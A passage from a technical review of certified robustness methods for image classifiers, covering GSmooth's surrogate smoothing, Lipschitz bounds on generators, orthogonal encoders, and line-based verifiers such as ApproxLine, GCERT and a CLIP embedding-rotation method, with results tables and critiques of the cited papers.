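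Given this near match, a better proof for the same smoothed classifier could raise certified accuracy at this radius by at most half a point. The low result for defocus blur therefore comes mostly from the classifier, which has to recognise small pictures under heavy blur and two kinds of noise. A smaller M* could still help indirectly by allowing the same radius with less noise.

For rotational blur, defocus blur and pixelation, GSmooth's certified accuracy exceeds the ordinary network's accuracy under attack by 7 to 8 percentage points. Since accuracy under attack is an upper limit on robustness, GSmooth is more robust here if its certificates hold for the actual image changes. The improvement is much larger for Gaussian blur, where the ordinary network falls to 3.4%, and very small for rotation. A comparison with an unsmoothed network trained on the same blurred pictures would have been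 useful, because some of the gain may come from the training data rather than the smoothing.

The attacks may also have been weaker than they sound, because an attacker with only one parameter to choose often can't do much better than apply the strongest permitted blur. Hao and colleagues don't say whether the attacks used the surrogate or the original program. An attack through the surrogate alone would test the certificate for the learned model but miss any difference between that model and the real blur.

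On the fixed test corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, accuracy was much higher:

| Corruption | GSmooth | TSS | AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom blur | 77.1% | 75.2% | 70.8% |
| Defocus blur | 76.8% | 75.6% | 72.2% |
| Pixelation | 76.7% | 76.0% | 50.9% |
| Gaussian blur | 76.0% | 75.8% | 67.4% |
| Brightness | 72.1% | 71.8% | 82.4% |
| Motion blur | 70.5% | 70.2% | 68.6% |

GSmooth reached 76.8% accuracy on the benchmark's defocus blur, compared with 25.5% under attack. The benchmark's blur is probably much milder than blur with a radius of 5. GSmooth leads TSS by at most 1.9 points on these corruptions, and AugMix is about 10 points better than GSmooth on brightness. The surrogate's main advantage is therefore that it provides a proof for defocus blur, zoom blur and pixelation, where TSS has no certificate.

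### Choosing the two kinds of noise

For rotational blur, Hao and colleagues measured certified accuracy with different combinations of noise. These are the CIFAR-10 results:

| Parameter noise σ₁ | σ₂ = 0.05 | σ₂ = 0.10 | σ₂ = 0.15 | σ₂ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44.3% | 46.4% | 35.5% | 16.1% |
| 0.25 | 45.7% | 47.1% | 38.3% | 18.9% |
| 0.5 | 46.5% | 48.4% | 38.8% | 18.3% |
| 0.75 | 42.1% | 45.5% | 36.6% | 17.0% |

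The augmented noise matters far more than the parameter noise. Increasing σ₂ from 0.10 to 0.25 reduces certified accuracy by roughly 30 points, while changing σ₁ from 0.1 to 0.75 changes it by at most about 4 points. A plausible reason is that rotational blur of random strength leaves much of a picture intact, whereas the augmented noise disturbs every entry of the inner code. But with too little augmented noise, the residual makes M* large, and the best value in the table is σ₂ = 0.10. CIFAR-100 shows the same pattern, with a peak of 27.2% at σ₁ = 0.25 and σ₂ = 0.10.

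The best CIFAR-10 figure, 48.4%, is higher than the 39.7% in the main results. A smaller radius could explain the difference, but Hao and colleagues don't state which radius they used in this test. On CIFAR-100, the best figure equals the one in the main results, which would suggest that the radius was the same.

The parameter must have different units in this test. M* is at least 1/σ₁, so the certified radius can't be much above 3.8σ₁, even if all 100,000 votes agree. This limit is 0.38 for σ₁ = 0.1 and about 2.9 for σ₁ = 0.75, so none of these settings could certify a radius of 10. Presumably the program rescales the blur parameter before adding the noise. Anyone reproducing the results would need to know the scale.

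For zoom blur, Hao and colleagues compared uniform, exponential and folded Gaussian noise for the parameter. The folded Gaussian discards the sign so that the parameter is never negative. Uniform noise was better on average for small radii, and exponential noise for large ones. All three distributions have a sharp edge, but Theorem 2 assumes a smooth density over all real values. Certificates for these distributions therefore need an additional argument at the edge, like the one Li and colleagues used for Gaussian blur.

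Hao and colleagues also compared pictures with noise of standard deviation 0.2 added either to the pixels or to the inner code of the zoom-blur surrogate. They judged that noise in the inner code preserves shapes better, though both kinds degrade the picture severely. The comparison has limited value because the scale of the inner code is arbitrary. If F₁ and F₂ produced numbers twice as large and H first halved them, the surrogate would return the same pictures, but noise of 0.2 would have only half the effect. The residual would also double, so the radius would change unless σ₂ doubled too. A value of σ₂ is therefore meaningful only for a particular surrogate.

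### Snow and other weather

Hao and colleagues introduce their paper with a picture of snow at increasing severity, but they report no certified accuracy for snow, fog or any other weather effect. Their tests on CIFAR-10-C also cover only deterministic corruptions, which always produce the same result for the same picture and parameter.

There may be a technical reason for the restriction besides convenience. A snow program places flakes at random, so the same picture and severity have many correct outputs. With an L1 loss, the best prediction for each pixel is its median value over these outputs. If a flake covers the pixel less than half of the time, the median is close to the value without a flake. A surrogate that receives only the picture and the severity would therefore tend to learn a general change in tone and leave out the flakes.

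To reproduce the flakes, the surrogate would need their positions as part of θ. The theorem allows θ to have thousands of entries, but the certificate would then require adding noise to the pattern of flakes and searching for M* over all possible patterns. Wong and Kolter's generator handles such variation more naturally because its latent code can encode a pattern, but in their experiments the codes for snow lay beyond the radii they could certify.

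Researchers continue to use learned models of weather for training. *From Snow to Rain* (2026) compares versions of Robey and colleagues' training methods on traffic signs in snow and rain. It measures accuracy, the amount of computation required, and calibration, which is how well a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy.

Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, include weather filters in their certificates. They represent a change such as rain as movement along a direction in the latent space of a generative model, and verify the classifier on the resulting line segment without adding random noise. They consider probabilistic certificates for blur less desirable where security is critical, and GSmooth's certificates are probabilistic.

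### GSmooth in a later comparison

Korzh and colleagues compared GSmooth with General Lipschitz, their numerical method for transformations with a composition rule. On ImageNet, they report 67% for GSmooth and 69% for General Lipschitz against brightness changes of up to 40%. For translations of up to 56 pixels in each direction, the figures are 45% and 49%. For contrast and brightness together, both methods reach 62%.

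For Gaussian blur, however, Korzh and colleagues report 0.0% for GSmooth on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whereas Hao and colleagues reported 67.4% on CIFAR-10 and 22.1% on CIFAR-100. The blur ranges may differ, and Korzh and colleagues don't explain how they obtained their GSmooth figures. Gaussian blur has a composition rule, and GSmooth's certificate for it is essentially the one that gives TSS 75.4% in the same CIFAR-10 comparison. The zeros therefore probably result from an unsuitable setting, such as the wrong noise distribution, rather than a limit of the method.

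Korzh and colleagues also object that GSmooth requires a surrogate and doesn't scale to large datasets. The ImageNet figures they report for GSmooth all concern changes that need no surrogate, so they don't contradict this objection. Hao and colleagues call their algorithm scalable, but they tested it only on pictures of up to 32 × 32 pixels. At ImageNet resolution, the inner code would have about 150,000 entries, and the augmented noise would have to cover all of them. With the same σ₂, the norm of this noise would be seven times as large as on CIFAR-10. Whether a classifier could still recognise the pictures depends on how much of the noise H removes.

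In an appendix, Korzh and colleagues suggest extending their method to changes without a composition rule by adding Gaussian noise to every pixel after the random transformation. This noise makes the distribution of noisy pictures smooth even where the transformation alone would leave it concentrated on a thin curve. The augmented noise in GSmooth solves the same problem in the inner code. Korzh and colleagues set the pixel noise to zero in their ImageNet and CIFAR experiments, so the results don't show how large a radius it would allow.

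## Lipschitz bounds on generators and surrogates

GSmooth's certified radius depends on the bound M*, whereas smoothing a generator's latent code needs no such bound. A Lipschitz bound is needed when there is a network between what the attacker changes and the point where noise is added or another proof method is applied, because the network could turn a small change into a large one.

### From a pixel radius to a latent radius

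Suppose a classifier provably keeps its label for every picture within an ℓ2 distance ρ of g(z), the picture that a generator g makes from the code z. The proof may come from pixel noise or from a known Lipschitz constant K of the classifier. For the second case, *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives ρ = (s₁ − s₂)/(√2·K), where s₁ and s₂ are the two highest class scores. With K = 1 and a score gap of 0.71, ρ is about 0.5.

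If g has Lipschitz constant L, then

‖g(z′) − g(z)‖ ≤ L‖z′ − z‖.

Every code within ρ/L of z therefore produces a picture within ρ of g(z), and the label stays the same. With ρ = 0.5 and, for illustration, L = 50, the certified latent radius is 0.01.

The advantage of this route is that the classifier works directly on the image it receives, so the guarantee applies to the deployed system even if latent codes don't add.

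The guarantee is usually weak because every picture it covers lies within 0.5 of g(z), where the pixel certificate already covered it. Rescaling the code would increase the radius of 0.01 but wouldn't help. A generator that first divided its code by 50 would have a constant of 1 and a radius of 0.5, but the certificate would cover exactly the same pictures. On CIFAR-10, a random member of Wong and Kolter's learned sets had a mean squared distance of 0.029 from the real corrupted picture, which over 3,072 pixel values is an ℓ2 distance of about 9.4. Changes of that size fall outside a pixel radius of 0.5 whatever the value of L.

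The conversion itself also loosens the bound, because it assumes that the image keeps moving in one direction at the maximum rate as the code changes. Wong and Kolter's learned set has a radius of 28, so with L = 50 the bound allows a code at the edge of the set to move the image by 1,400. But two CIFAR-10 images with pixel values between 0 and 1 are at most √3072, or about 55, apart.

### Why good generators have large constants

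Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022) prove in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?* that the generator of a variational autoencoder or a GAN needs a large Lipschitz constant to fit data that fall into well-separated clusters. The generator maps Gaussian-distributed codes to images continuously, so the codes between those for two clusters must produce images between the clusters.

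For example, suppose the code has a single entry and the generator should make two equally common kinds of picture that are 10 apart, with at most 1% of its output in between. The middle 1% of a standard Gaussian is an interval 0.025 wide. The generator has to move the picture by 10 within that interval, so its Lipschitz constant must be at least 400.

*Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026), which concerns models that imitate demonstrated actions, also shows that a generator with a small Lipschitz constant can't give substantial probability to many separate clusters. The same limit applies to the decoder of a CVAE. Wong and Kolter's decoder has to produce 12 kinds of corruption, so lowering its Lipschitz constant could make it omit some of them.

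Developers can reduce the Lipschitz constant. *Unveiling the Latent Space Geometry of Push-Forward Generative Models* (2022) lists clipping the weights, penalising large gradients, and penalising the spectral norm of each layer, which is the most that the layer can stretch any input. BigGAN uses a form of the last method in its generator. A gradient penalty, however, acts only at the points sampled in training, so it doesn't prove a bound anywhere else.

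### Computing a generator's constant

The simplest sound bound multiplies the Lipschitz constants of the layers. A linear layer's constant is its spectral norm, and common activation functions have a constant of 1. Brau and colleagues say this product is typically far too pessimistic.

The product of the layers' norms is a pessimistic bound because it assumes that the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product of the norms is 100. The error also compounds with depth. Ten layers with a norm of 1.5 each give a bound of about 58.

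Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a network with ReLU activations (which replace negative values with zero) is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for large networks is unlikely to exist. Jordan and Dimakis (2021), in *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models*, compute a tighter upper bound that holds for a chosen region of codes. They enclose the region in a zonotope, a shape obtained by applying a linear map to a box, and pass it through the generator layer by layer, enlarging it wherever an activation function would bend it. This gives a range for the input of every activation. The slope of the ReLU is 1 if the range is entirely positive, 0 if it is entirely negative, and could be either otherwise.

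They then use these slope ranges to run backpropagation with zonotopes in place of vectors. The result contains every gradient the network could have in the region, and the largest norm in it bounds the Lipschitz constant. A smaller region leaves fewer slopes undecided, which tends to give a tighter bound.

Jordan and Dimakis applied the method to variational autoencoders and DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They report much tighter bounds than other methods that can handle image outputs of this size. But they measure the change in the picture by the sum of the absolute pixel changes. This sum is a valid upper limit on the ℓ2 distance, but it is 55 times that distance when all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture change equally. Even a perfect value of L would leave the latent certificate inside the pixel ball.

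### Smoothing after an orthogonal encoder

A Lipschitz bound is more useful when the network comes before the noise and the designer can fix the network's Lipschitz constant in advance. *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* (Zeng, Su and Huang, 2021) splits a classifier into an encoder, which processes the image first, and a remaining network, which assigns the label, and adds Gaussian noise to the encoder's output. The "latent space" is an inner layer of the classifier, and no generative model is involved.

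The usual formula gives a radius R_z for changes in the encoder's output. If the encoder has Lipschitz constant L, a pixel change of size δ moves its output by at most Lδ, so the certificate covers all pixel changes smaller than R_z/L, which equals R_z when L = 1.

To get L = 1, Zeng and colleagues build the encoder from orthogonal convolutions. An orthogonal linear map, such as a rotation, preserves the length of every vector. One way to construct such a map is the Cayley transform, which takes any matrix A with Aᵀ = −A and computes

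Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

Q is always orthogonal, so training can adjust A freely. For example, if A is a 2×2 matrix with zeros on the diagonal and 1 and −1 off the diagonal, Q is a quarter turn.

A convolution corresponds to a huge matrix that would take a lot of computation to invert. A Fourier transform splits it into one small matrix per spatial frequency, with as many rows as the layer has channels. The algorithm applies the Cayley transform to each small matrix and then applies the inverse Fourier transform to the results.

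The activation functions must not stretch distances either. ReLU satisfies this, but it discards negative values, which weakens the signal and the gradients in a deep encoder. Zeng and colleagues use GroupSort, which divides the activations into groups and sorts each group in ascending order. It turns (3, −1) into (−1, 3), whereas ReLU would give (3, 0). Sorting keeps all the values, so the length of the vector stays the same.

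The encoder can shrink the distance between two pictures, although Zeng and colleagues state that it preserves all such distances exactly. For example, GroupSort maps both (1, 2) and (2, 1) to (1, 2). The encoder's shortcuts, which average a layer's input with its output, can also shrink distances. The certificate remains valid because it only requires that distances not grow, but the true robust radius may be larger than the certified one.

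The method aims to speed up smoothing by running the encoder once per picture and only the later layers on each noisy copy. Ordinary smoothing runs the whole network on every noisy copy. The table compares the two, with about half of the network's shortcuts made orthogonal. The average certified radius is over the evaluated test pictures.

| Data and noise σ | Average radius, pixel noise | Average radius, latent noise | Accuracy, pixel noise | Accuracy, latent noise | Seconds per picture, pixel noise | Seconds per picture, latent noise |
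|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 0.472 | 0.444 | 80.8% | 77.6% | 11.2 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.50 | 0.564 | 0.533 | 68.2% | 66.7% | 12.7 | 7.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.00 | 0.532 | 0.524 | 49.4% | 50.7% | 13.0 | 8.0 |
| ImageNet, 0.25 | 0.654 | 0.532 | 73.9% | 69.7% | 99.8 | 47.9 |
| ImageNet, 0.50 | 1.166 | 1.063 | 71.9% | 68.5% | 87.7 | 48.1 |
| ImageNet, 1.00 | 2.123 | 1.854 | 69.2% | 65.1% | 87.9 | 46.9 |

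Certification takes roughly a third less time on CIFAR-10 and half as long on ImageNet, with a modest loss of radius. The time is saved by skipping layers. The latent space is no smaller than the image space on CIFAR-10, where the latent array had 32,768 entries and the picture had 3,072. The absolute ImageNet figures should be treated with some caution, because the table gives 69.2% accuracy for pixel noise with σ = 1, whereas Cohen and colleagues had reported 44%.

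Making more of the network orthogonal speeds up certification further but lowers accuracy. With 13 of 18 shortcuts replaced, certification on CIFAR-10 took about 6 seconds, but accuracy without any noise fell from 93.2% to 79.4%. Zeng and colleagues suggest that deep orthogonal networks are hard to train and can represent fewer functions.

All these certificates concern small pixel changes. The encoder makes pixel smoothing cheaper, but it does nothing to bring blur or snow within reach.

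### Encoders that ignore irrelevant features

Qiao, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness*, train the same kind of encoder to ignore features that predict the label only in some data, such as the colour of a digit. In one experiment, they reversed the correlation between colour and label from training to testing. Their method, GLEAN, had an average certified radius of 0.247, against 0.052 for the best of four smoothing methods without this training.

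The Lipschitz constraint contributes little to that gain. Qiao and colleagues found that removing it lowered certified accuracy only slightly, and this comparison is hard to interpret because an unconstrained encoder's latent radius has no known equivalent in pixels. The constraint matters because it makes the conversion from latent radius to pixel radius valid.

Their theorem on the conversion contains a slip. It defines the smoothed classifier with noise added to the picture before encoding, but the radius comes from noise added after encoding. These are different classifiers, and the bound on the encoder proves the result only for the second. GLEAN's guarantee across datasets covers two pictures that the encoder maps to the same representation. Nothing ensures that the encoder does this for a digit in two colours, so GLEAN does not certify a change of colour or background as such.

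Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) state in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* that if a learned map turns an observation into the centre of the noise, a certificate for changes to the observation needs a verified bound on how far those changes can move the centre.

Even a verified bound is not enough if the system discards some of the noisy samples. Suppose it keeps one sample in ten, and 90% of those receive the winning label. The ordinary formula needs the winning label's share of all samples, which is 9%. Using 90% instead can give a radius that is too large, because the share of samples kept also changes as the centre moves. Khilji and colleagues tested a published CIFAR-10 classifier that kept only confident predictions, and confirmed label changes inside the claimed radius for 12 of 128 pictures.

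They also prove that the ordinary formula remains valid if only the samples inside a fixed convex set are kept. Wong and Kolter's learned set is a ball of latent codes, which is convex, so one could discard random codes outside it and still certify from the remaining votes. With σ = 1.22, about four fifths of the codes would remain, but with σ = 3.19 practically none would. The proof does not cover a filter that discards unrealistic pictures, because the codes it keeps need not form a convex set.

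### How GSmooth estimates M*

Like the orthogonal encoder, GSmooth's F₂ encodes the received image before the noise is added. But F₂ has no fixed Lipschitz constant, and the attacker changes a blur parameter ξ rather than individual pixels. Hao and colleagues therefore have to find the largest value of the residual ‖J − A₁‖, where J describes how the inner code changes with ξ and A₁ how it changes with the parameter noise.

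For a change with few parameters, they evaluate the residual at points across the range of ξ and take the maximum. They acknowledge that this remains a challenge with many parameters.

At each point they need the norm of a matrix. They avoid computing the whole matrix by using

‖J − A₁‖ = max over unit vectors u of ‖(J − A₁)ᵀu‖.

For a given u, the vector (J − A₁)ᵀu is the gradient, with respect to ξ, of the inner product of u with F₂(y(ξ)) − A₁ξ. Each step of the algorithm computes this gradient with one backpropagation, then adjusts u to make the gradient longer.

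This is the standard task of finding a matrix's largest singular value, which simple iterations solve reliably, with a small error if they stop early. Hao and colleagues call it a simple convex optimisation problem, but it is not convex, because it maximises a convex function over a sphere.

The procedure is also unnecessary for the blurs and pixelation they tested. They describe the matrix as n × n, where n is the number of pixel values, but J has only one column per transformation parameter. With one parameter, the norm is the length of that column, which a single forward pass that carries derivatives along can compute. The iteration saves work only when there are many parameters, but then the search over ξ becomes infeasible.

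### Why the search can make the radius too large

The search evaluates the residual, or a lower estimate of it, at points in the range, so it can underestimate the maximum but cannot overestimate it, apart from rounding error. If M* is too low, the certified radius is too large.

In the earlier example with σ₁ = 0.25, σ₂ = 0.1, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, a residual of 0.3 gave M* = 5 and a radius of 0.256. If the residual actually reaches 0.6, M* is √(16 + 36), or 7.2, and the formula gives a radius of only 0.178. The sampling procedure limits the probability of an error in pA, but nothing comparable limits the error in M*.

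The danger is smaller than this example suggests if the search misses only a narrow peak. The drop in the winning score depends on the residual along the whole path from no blur to the attacker's blur, so a narrow peak adds little. With one parameter and a fine grid, a serious error seems unlikely. In the attacks by Hao and colleagues, accuracy never fell below certified accuracy, which is consistent with this. But these attacks also search for a maximum and could miss it, so GSmooth's radii are, strictly speaking, only estimates until someone proves an upper bound on M*.

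### What a sound bound would cost

Multiplying the layer norms would give an upper bound on M*, but it would probably be too large to be useful. The path from ξ to the inner code runs through the whole surrogate and then through F₂ again. Hao and colleagues also use GroupNorm layers, which divide groups of activations by their standard deviation. When that deviation is close to zero, the layer can amplify a change by a factor of about 300 with the usual settings, so two such layers would contribute a factor of about 100,000 to the product.

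Dividing the range of ξ into short intervals and bounding the residual on each would tighten interval or zonotope bounds like those of Jordan and Dimakis. The proof would then cover the points between grid values, but it would have to be repeated for every picture because the residual depends on the picture.

With a linear F₁, there is also a way to avoid M* altogether. For any particular blur ξ, one can encode the blurred and unblurred pictures and compute the difference

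r(ξ) = F₂(y(ξ)) − F₂(y(0)) − A₁ξ.

The attack then shifts the noise by exactly ξ in θ and r(ξ) in θ′. In standard deviations, the length of this shift is

√(‖ξ‖²/σ₁² + ‖r(ξ)‖²/σ₂²),

which is never more than M*‖ξ‖. The prediction is safe at ξ if the length is below ½(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)). This follows directly from the way GSmooth adds its noise, and it requires no derivatives.

A Lipschitz bound is still necessary between grid points, but it can be much cruder because it only has to cover a short distance. In the example above, if the inner code has been proved to move by at most 100 per unit of ξ and grid points are 0.0001 apart, the code can move by at most 0.005 from its value at the nearest point. This adds at most 0.05 standard deviations to the shift, which must stay below 1.28. Checking blurs up to 0.256 would take about 2,560 points, far fewer than the 100,000 votes that smoothing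 often uses.

If the best proven bound were 1,000,000 instead of 100, the same check would need more than 25 million points per picture. Adding a second parameter would square the number of points, to about 6.5 million even with the bound of 100. A sound certificate therefore looks feasible for a blur with one parameter and a reasonably tight bound, but not for a snow pattern with thousands of parameters.

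Another option is to build the surrogate from layers with known Lipschitz constants, as Zeng and colleagues did for their encoder. Defocus blur averages neighbouring pixels, so for a fixed blur radius it does not increase the distance between two images, apart from effects at the edges. A surrogate under the same restriction could therefore approximate it in principle. However, deep orthogonal networks lose accuracy on CIFAR-10, which suggests that the restriction might make the approximation worse. Hao and colleagues did not test such a surrogate.

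## Alternatives to smoothing in latent space

Randomized smoothing certifies a vote over noisy images, so the guarantee applies only if the deployed system takes the same vote. The alternatives below can certify an ordinary network that processes each image once. If a classifier provably gives the same label to every image that a generator G produces from a set of latent codes, the guarantee holds even when applying two changes in a row isn't equivalent to adding their codes. However, such a proof usually has to account for the computation inside both the generator and the classifier, which limits the size of these networks or the variety of changes the proof can cover.

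### Following a line of latent codes

An edit such as turning a head corresponds roughly to a line segment in latent space. If all the activation functions are ReLUs, it is fairly easy to follow this segment through the networks. A linear layer maps a line segment to another line segment, so only the endpoints need computing. A ReLU layer bends the segment wherever the input of a neuron crosses zero. Splitting it at those points gives a chain of straight pieces, which the next layer can process in the same way. After the last layer, the chain contains exactly the outputs that the edit can produce, and one can check whether any part of it lies in another class.

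ExactLine, an earlier method by Sotoudeh and Thakur, works this way, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of layers. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, note that this is seldom a problem for a classifier alone, but that better generators tend to bend the line into more pieces. Their verifier, ApproxLine, replaces runs of short neighbouring pieces with a box, which is a range of values for each neuron. Interval arithmetic then computes the smallest and largest values that the next layer can produce from the box. The box contains everything it replaces and other points too, so any proof is still valid, but the verifier may fail to prove a property that holds.

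Each piece also has a weight, the share of the original segment it came from. In a small example by Mirman and colleagues, a ReLU layer splits a chain of four pieces into six. ApproxLine puts five of them, with a total weight of 0.6, into one box. The whole box lies on the correct side of the decision boundary and the remaining piece crosses it, so at least 60% of the edits keep the label. Without random sampling, ApproxLine can prove that a label holds for the entire segment or, failing that, give lower and upper limits on the share for which it holds.

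Many verifiers enclose all the images in a single convex region, which is simpler but requires them to prove the label for unrealistic images too. A convex region that contains two images also contains their pixel-by-pixel average. For a head turned left and the same head turned right, that average is a double exposure. Mirman and colleagues tried three methods of this kind on faces or digits, and none could prove anything.

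They tested ApproxLine on 64 × 64 pixel faces from CelebA, with a generator of 74,128 neurons and a detector of 24,676 neurons for 40 attributes. For 100 pairs of photographs, they calculated how much of the line between the two codes leaves the attributes unchanged. On average, the lower and upper limits were less than 0.002 apart and took under 30 seconds to compute. The exact method often ran out of memory, and random sampling at 99.99% confidence often failed to reach this precision within 60 seconds. (For a share near one half, an interval that narrow takes almost four million samples.)

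ApproxLine proved that 32 of the 40 attributes stay the same throughout the turn from one face to its mirror image. For an edit that adds a moustache, it proved this for 30 attributes, including "bald" and "young". The attribute "no beard" kept its value for between 83.522% and 83.528% of the edit. Such a failure can come from the generator or the detector. If the generator also adds stubble to the chin, the detector's new answer is correct. Mirman, Hägele and colleagues (2021) call a later version of the verifier GenProve in *Robustness Certification with Generative Models*.

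### GCERT: making each line a single edit

A line between two photographs may describe an edit poorly. Yuan and colleagues point out that certifying a dog's change of posture this way requires pictures of the dog both standing and lying down. Gender may also change along a line between two faces at different angles, and a line from a picture to a copy rotated by 30° may pass through a rotation of 90°. Their framework, GCERT, instead searches for latent directions that each change one thing (independence) and trains the generator so that the image changes steadily along them (continuity).

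To find the directions for a code z, GCERT computes the Jacobian J, the matrix that describes how each pixel responds to a small change in each latent entry. It separates JᵀJ into a low-rank matrix and noise, then applies a singular value decomposition to the low-rank part. This gives a set of perpendicular directions that change the image, about 35 for the face dataset CelebA-HQ. To edit only the eyes, GCERT finds directions that change the eye pixels and keeps only the component that leaves the rest of the image unchanged.

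However, perpendicular directions may not match the attributes that people would name. The Jacobian also describes only small changes near z, so a direction that at first changes only hair colour could change something else farther from z.

For continuity, GCERT adds a penalty to the generator's training. It draws two codes z₀ and z₁ and a random fraction λ, takes the code z_λ that lies this fraction of the way from z₀ to z₁, and penalises

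‖λG(z₁) + (1 − λ)G(z₀) − G(z_λ)‖.

The minus sign before the second term in the printed formula must be a mistake, since at λ = 0 it would penalise the generator for producing the correct image. The penalty is zero when the intermediate image is a pixel-by-pixel blend of the two end images. For two positions of a head, this blend is again a double exposure. The usual training loss, which favours realistic images, has to counteract the penalty's tendency to produce such blends.

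Yuan and colleagues checked the result on rotation, translation, scaling and shearing by drawing a rectangle around the object in each generated image. In 10,000 checks, no intermediate image fell outside the range set by the two end images. This shows that the generator doesn't overshoot, but it could still skip some angles in between. For changes of style or expression, they relied mainly on visual inspection because no exact reference exists.

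GCERT passes the resulting line segment to an existing verifier. Generators usually end in a sigmoid or a similar smooth function, which turns straight segments into curves. When they need an exact result, Yuan and colleagues replace this function with a clipping function built from ReLUs. The computation required then grows polynomially with the width of the layers, whereas exact verification over a region of many dimensions grows exponentially.

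The table shows exact results from ExactLine for four small networks. The tolerance is how far a digit can be changed before the network labels it differently, averaged over 100 MNIST test images.

| Network | Seconds per image | Rotation | Translation | Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 fully connected layers | 0.98 | 41.1° | 6.5 pixels | 32% |
| 2 convolutional layers, 1 fully connected | 1.76 | 52.9° | 7.6 pixels | 39% |
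| 4 convolutional layers, 2 fully connected | 3.86 | 72.3° | 9.1 pixels | 44% |
| The same, trained on geometrically altered digits | 3.85 | 90.0° | 9.3 pixels | 51% |

DeepG bounds the pixels of a rotated image by calculation. For rotations of up to 30°, the average distance between a pixel's lower and upper bounds was 0.075 with GCERT and 0.120 with DeepG. But DeepG's bounds contain every truly rotated image, while GCERT's contain the images that its generator produces, so GCERT's narrower bounds are an advantage only if they don't leave out real rotations.

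For face recognition, Yuan and colleagues edited one photograph in each of 100 pairs and used GenProve to bound the share of edits that don't change whether the network classifies the pair as the same person. The share was between 97.6% and 100% for turning the head, between 95.0% and 98.1% for changing hair colour, and between 90.3% and 95.2% for changing the size of the nose. For closing the eyes or adding glasses, it was between 60.3% and 69.7%.

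They also certified a network that predicts steering angles from dashcam pictures of 256 × 128 pixels. A separate generator, trained on unpaired pictures from two kinds of weather, added rain or fog with a strength between 0 and 1. Of 500 pictures, they certified 97.5% for rain at strength 0.2 and 70.9% at 0.8. For fog, the figures were 96.2% and 61.7%. They used AI², a faster verifier that approximates every layer, so some of the failures may come from loose approximations instead of wrong steering angles. These are among the few certificates for anything like weather, and they cover changes in the fog's strength but not its shape.

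### Verifying a whole ball of codes

Wu and colleagues join the generator and classifier into one network. The verifier then has to prove that the label holds for every latent code in the ball that defines the learned perturbation set, not only for codes along a line.

Many verifiers handle ReLUs well but not the sigmoid at the end of a typical generator. A common solution is to enclose the curve between two straight lines. For inputs between 0 and 4, for example, the sigmoid rises from 0.5 to 0.982. A straight line between these endpoints is a valid lower bound, but at input 2 the line is at 0.741, while the sigmoid is 0.881. The verifier might therefore find a counterexample in which a pixel is 0.75 at input 2, which the real generator can't produce.

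Earlier verifiers for sigmoids stopped at this point without an answer. The algorithm of Wu and colleagues checks whether the counterexample is real. If it isn't, the algorithm tightens the approximation around it and tries again, until it proves the property or finds a real counterexample. In this example, two line segments that meet the curve at input 2 would exclude the false value. Refining only where a counterexample has appeared keeps the problem smaller than refining every sigmoid everywhere.

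### Rotating an embedding between two prompts

In *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026) certify CLIP's robustness without generating images. CLIP has one network that turns images into vectors of length 1, called embeddings, and another that does the same for text. To classify an image, CLIP compares its embedding with those of prompts such as "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of a samosa", and chooses the prompt with the largest inner product.

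Yang and colleagues define a change by two prompts, such as "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza". Their embeddings span a plane. The image's embedding z has a component of length r in this plane and a remainder z⊥ perpendicular to it. Rotating the first component and leaving the remainder alone gives

γ(φ) = r(cos φ · e₁ + sin φ · e₂) + z⊥,

where e₁ is the embedding of the first prompt and e₂ is the perpendicular direction in the plane towards the second. The vector keeps its length of 1. The angle φ starts at the image's own position in the plane and ends at that of the second prompt, or at that of a reference picture with the desired property.

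The score of one class minus that of another is then

m(φ) = A cos φ + B sin φ + C,

where A, B and C are numbers computed from the embeddings. The prediction can switch between the two classes only where m(φ) is zero, and elementary trigonometry gives those angles. With A = 0.03, B = −0.04 and C = 0.01, for instance, the difference starts at 0.04 for φ = 0 and reaches zero at 48.4°. Solving the equation for every pair of classes and sorting the solutions divides the whole rotation into intervals with a constant label. With 1,000 classes there are 499,500 equations, but each takes only a formula. The size of the image network hardly matters because it runs once.

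For one picture of gyoza, the label holds up to 0.77 on the "triangular" scale and then switches to "samosa". On this scale, 0 is the original picture and 1 is the angle of the target prompt. With "soft" as the target, the label changes to "dumplings" at 0.63. These switches are plausible, but 0.77 is a position in CLIP's embedding space rather than a measured shape, and there may be no picture with that embedding.

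Yang and colleagues allow for such a mismatch with a margin of error δ. If class y leads every other class c by more than δ‖u_y − u_c‖, where u_y and u_c are the embeddings of their prompts, then every embedding within δ of γ(φ) has the same label. They vary δ in their experiments but don't estimate it. They define it as a bound on the distance between the embeddings of a matching image and text, which makes the condition very hard to meet. The lead over class c can't exceed ‖u_y − u_c‖, so no certificate is possible for δ of 1 or more. Two unit vectors are less than 1 apart only if their inner product is above 0.5, and matching images and texts in CLIP typically have inner products well below that.

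To evaluate the rotation itself, they collected sequences of pictures in which a property gradually changes, some generated and some from existing datasets. They fitted an arc to the embeddings of each sequence and compared the share of this arc on which the label stays constant with the corresponding share of their own path. The table gives the average difference for some of the tests. The baseline blends the first and last pictures pixel by pixel.

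| Pictures and change | Pixel blend | Two prompts | Prompts and a reference picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated flowers, shape | 19.3% | 8.7% | 6.6% |
| Generated food, colour | 9.3% | 9.6% | 6.8% |
| Cars, viewpoint | 31.7% | 8.2% | 5.8% |
| Cars, colour | 32.8% | 11.3% | 6.2% |
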